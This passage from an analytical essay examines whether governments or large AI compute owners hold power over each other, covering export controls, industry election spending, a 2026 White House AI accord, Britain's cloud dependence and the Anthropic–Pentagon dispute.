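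China's government has the firmest control over its own companies. It stopped them from buying Nvidia chips they wanted. Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had also told state-funded data centers that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips. In 2020 it halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, the finance company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese compute owner that resisted an order would have little chance of winning in court.

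| Government | Powers it has used on compute | Powers available but not known to have been used on compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip export controls, limits on foreign rentals, sanctions, emergency electricity orders | Defense Production Act orders that put government work first |
| European Union | Sanctions that led a provider to suspend a customer | AI Act orders to restrict or recall a model |
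| China | Instructions about which chips companies may buy or install | Requisition of private equipment under its 2010 defense mobilization law |

Governments have mostly used powers that deny something to somebody. There is much less evidence that a democratic government can make a large compute owner run work it doesn't want to run.

### Influence over governments

Local opponents can stop data centers. Scotland paused new hyperscale projects in September 2026, which put 24 developments on hold. But a company that is blocked from building in one town can still help write national policy. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders worry that the focus on data centers distracts people from the power of AI companies and their widespread political and financial influence.

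The companies and their backers brought a lot of money to the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised \$125 million in 2025. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier AI. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend \$65 million on state elections. That is roughly four hours of the company's planned investment for 2026. Anthropic gave \$20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Companies also lobby between elections, and Meta alone spent about \$26 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

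Of these donors, only Meta is a major compute owner, so the sums are better evidence of the AI industry's influence than of influence that comes from owning chips. AI companies also disagree with each other, as Anthropic's donation shows. The industry's spending hasn't always succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, though much of the industry wanted the ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it had wanted.

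The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to interpret. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories held about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to rough estimates. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which held about another 35%, did not sign.

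The accord may be a victory for companies that wanted to avoid binding law, but because only the president polices it, it also leaves them dependent on his goodwill, particularly if he can order their models off the market. What happens when a signatory breaks a commitment will be much better evidence of the government's power over these companies than the accord's text.

Governments also need the owners' services. The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reports that the British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, as much as 80% of it with Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon has a ten-year contract worth £473 million to manage tax data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, said officials didn't know exactly how dependent they were. She called the US Cloud Act a "kill switch", although that law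 is mainly about handing over data. The US government would more likely use sanctions or export controls to order a company to stop service.

Britain can't easily punish a company that runs its tax system, so this reliance gives the provider some bargaining power. It may give Washington more. The University of Oxford reports that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. In its November 2026 report *Locked in*, the British think tank IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint alone and recommends pooling capabilities with other middle powers.

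The American government is in a stronger position because it can choose among domestic suppliers. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to \$9 billion in total. If one company refused a job, the Pentagon could offer it to the other three.

### When officials and owners act together

Governments and compute owners could cooperate instead of fighting for control, because each could give the other what it wants. A president may want surveillance, propaganda or loyal AI systems for the security services, while an owner wants permits, contracts and protection from competitors. If they cooperated, concentrated compute would strengthen whoever ran the government, and neither side would have much reason to restrain the other.

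The US government already has close ties to chip and AI companies. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Two months earlier, the Army made senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers. Such ties make it harder to count the government as an independent check on the companies. They don't prove that anyone abused power, though, and governments have long worked closely with arms manufacturers without democracy collapsing.

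Having several owners helps less here than it does against a single company's arbitrary refusal. A customer looking for compute needs only one willing owner, and so does an official looking for an accomplice. If each of six companies independently had an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all six would refuse is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

The official would find a partner about 75% of the time. One might be enough, because by the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, screening 50 million people's messages every day would take only about 2,100 modern chips.

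Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test so far. Anthropic refused two uses of its models, and the government punished the company. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon but said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard if those limits hold, but if the Pentagon can ignore them, it has replaced a reluctant supplier with a more willing one.

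### How to tell the three possibilities apart

The best test of whether governments can command compute owners is whether large owners sometimes obey orders that cost them a lot of money, and keep obeying after their lobbyists and lawyers have tried to stop those orders. Anthropic's 18 days without its best models are modest evidence that this happens. An order that made Microsoft or Amazon give up a profitable line of business for years would be much stronger evidence.

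If compute owners direct governments, we would expect officials to repeatedly drop rules that both they and most voters wanted after owners threaten to withhold investment or services. A government's refusal to enforce the White House accord against a signatory would fit this pattern, but it would also be consistent with the government never having meant to enforce the accord.

If governments and compute owners act together, we would expect the harm to fall on others, such as rival companies, journalists or opposition parties. One sign would be regulators pursuing only companies that have quarrelled with the president. Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, which is somewhat concerning. But the government's request to OpenAI later that month suggests it was not only punishing Anthropic.

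The June episode should lower estimates of how far an American AI company can defy its own government. It is a weaker reason to lower estimates of power concentration, because the power to switch off a model went to a few officials, whose letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no specific details. Estimates of concentration should fall if Congress sets clear limits on these powers and courts enforce them while an order is still in effect. They should rise if a government uses the Defense Production Act to move compute from a critic to a supporter, or if owners that help officials against their opponents start to get scarce grid connections and contracts ahead of others.
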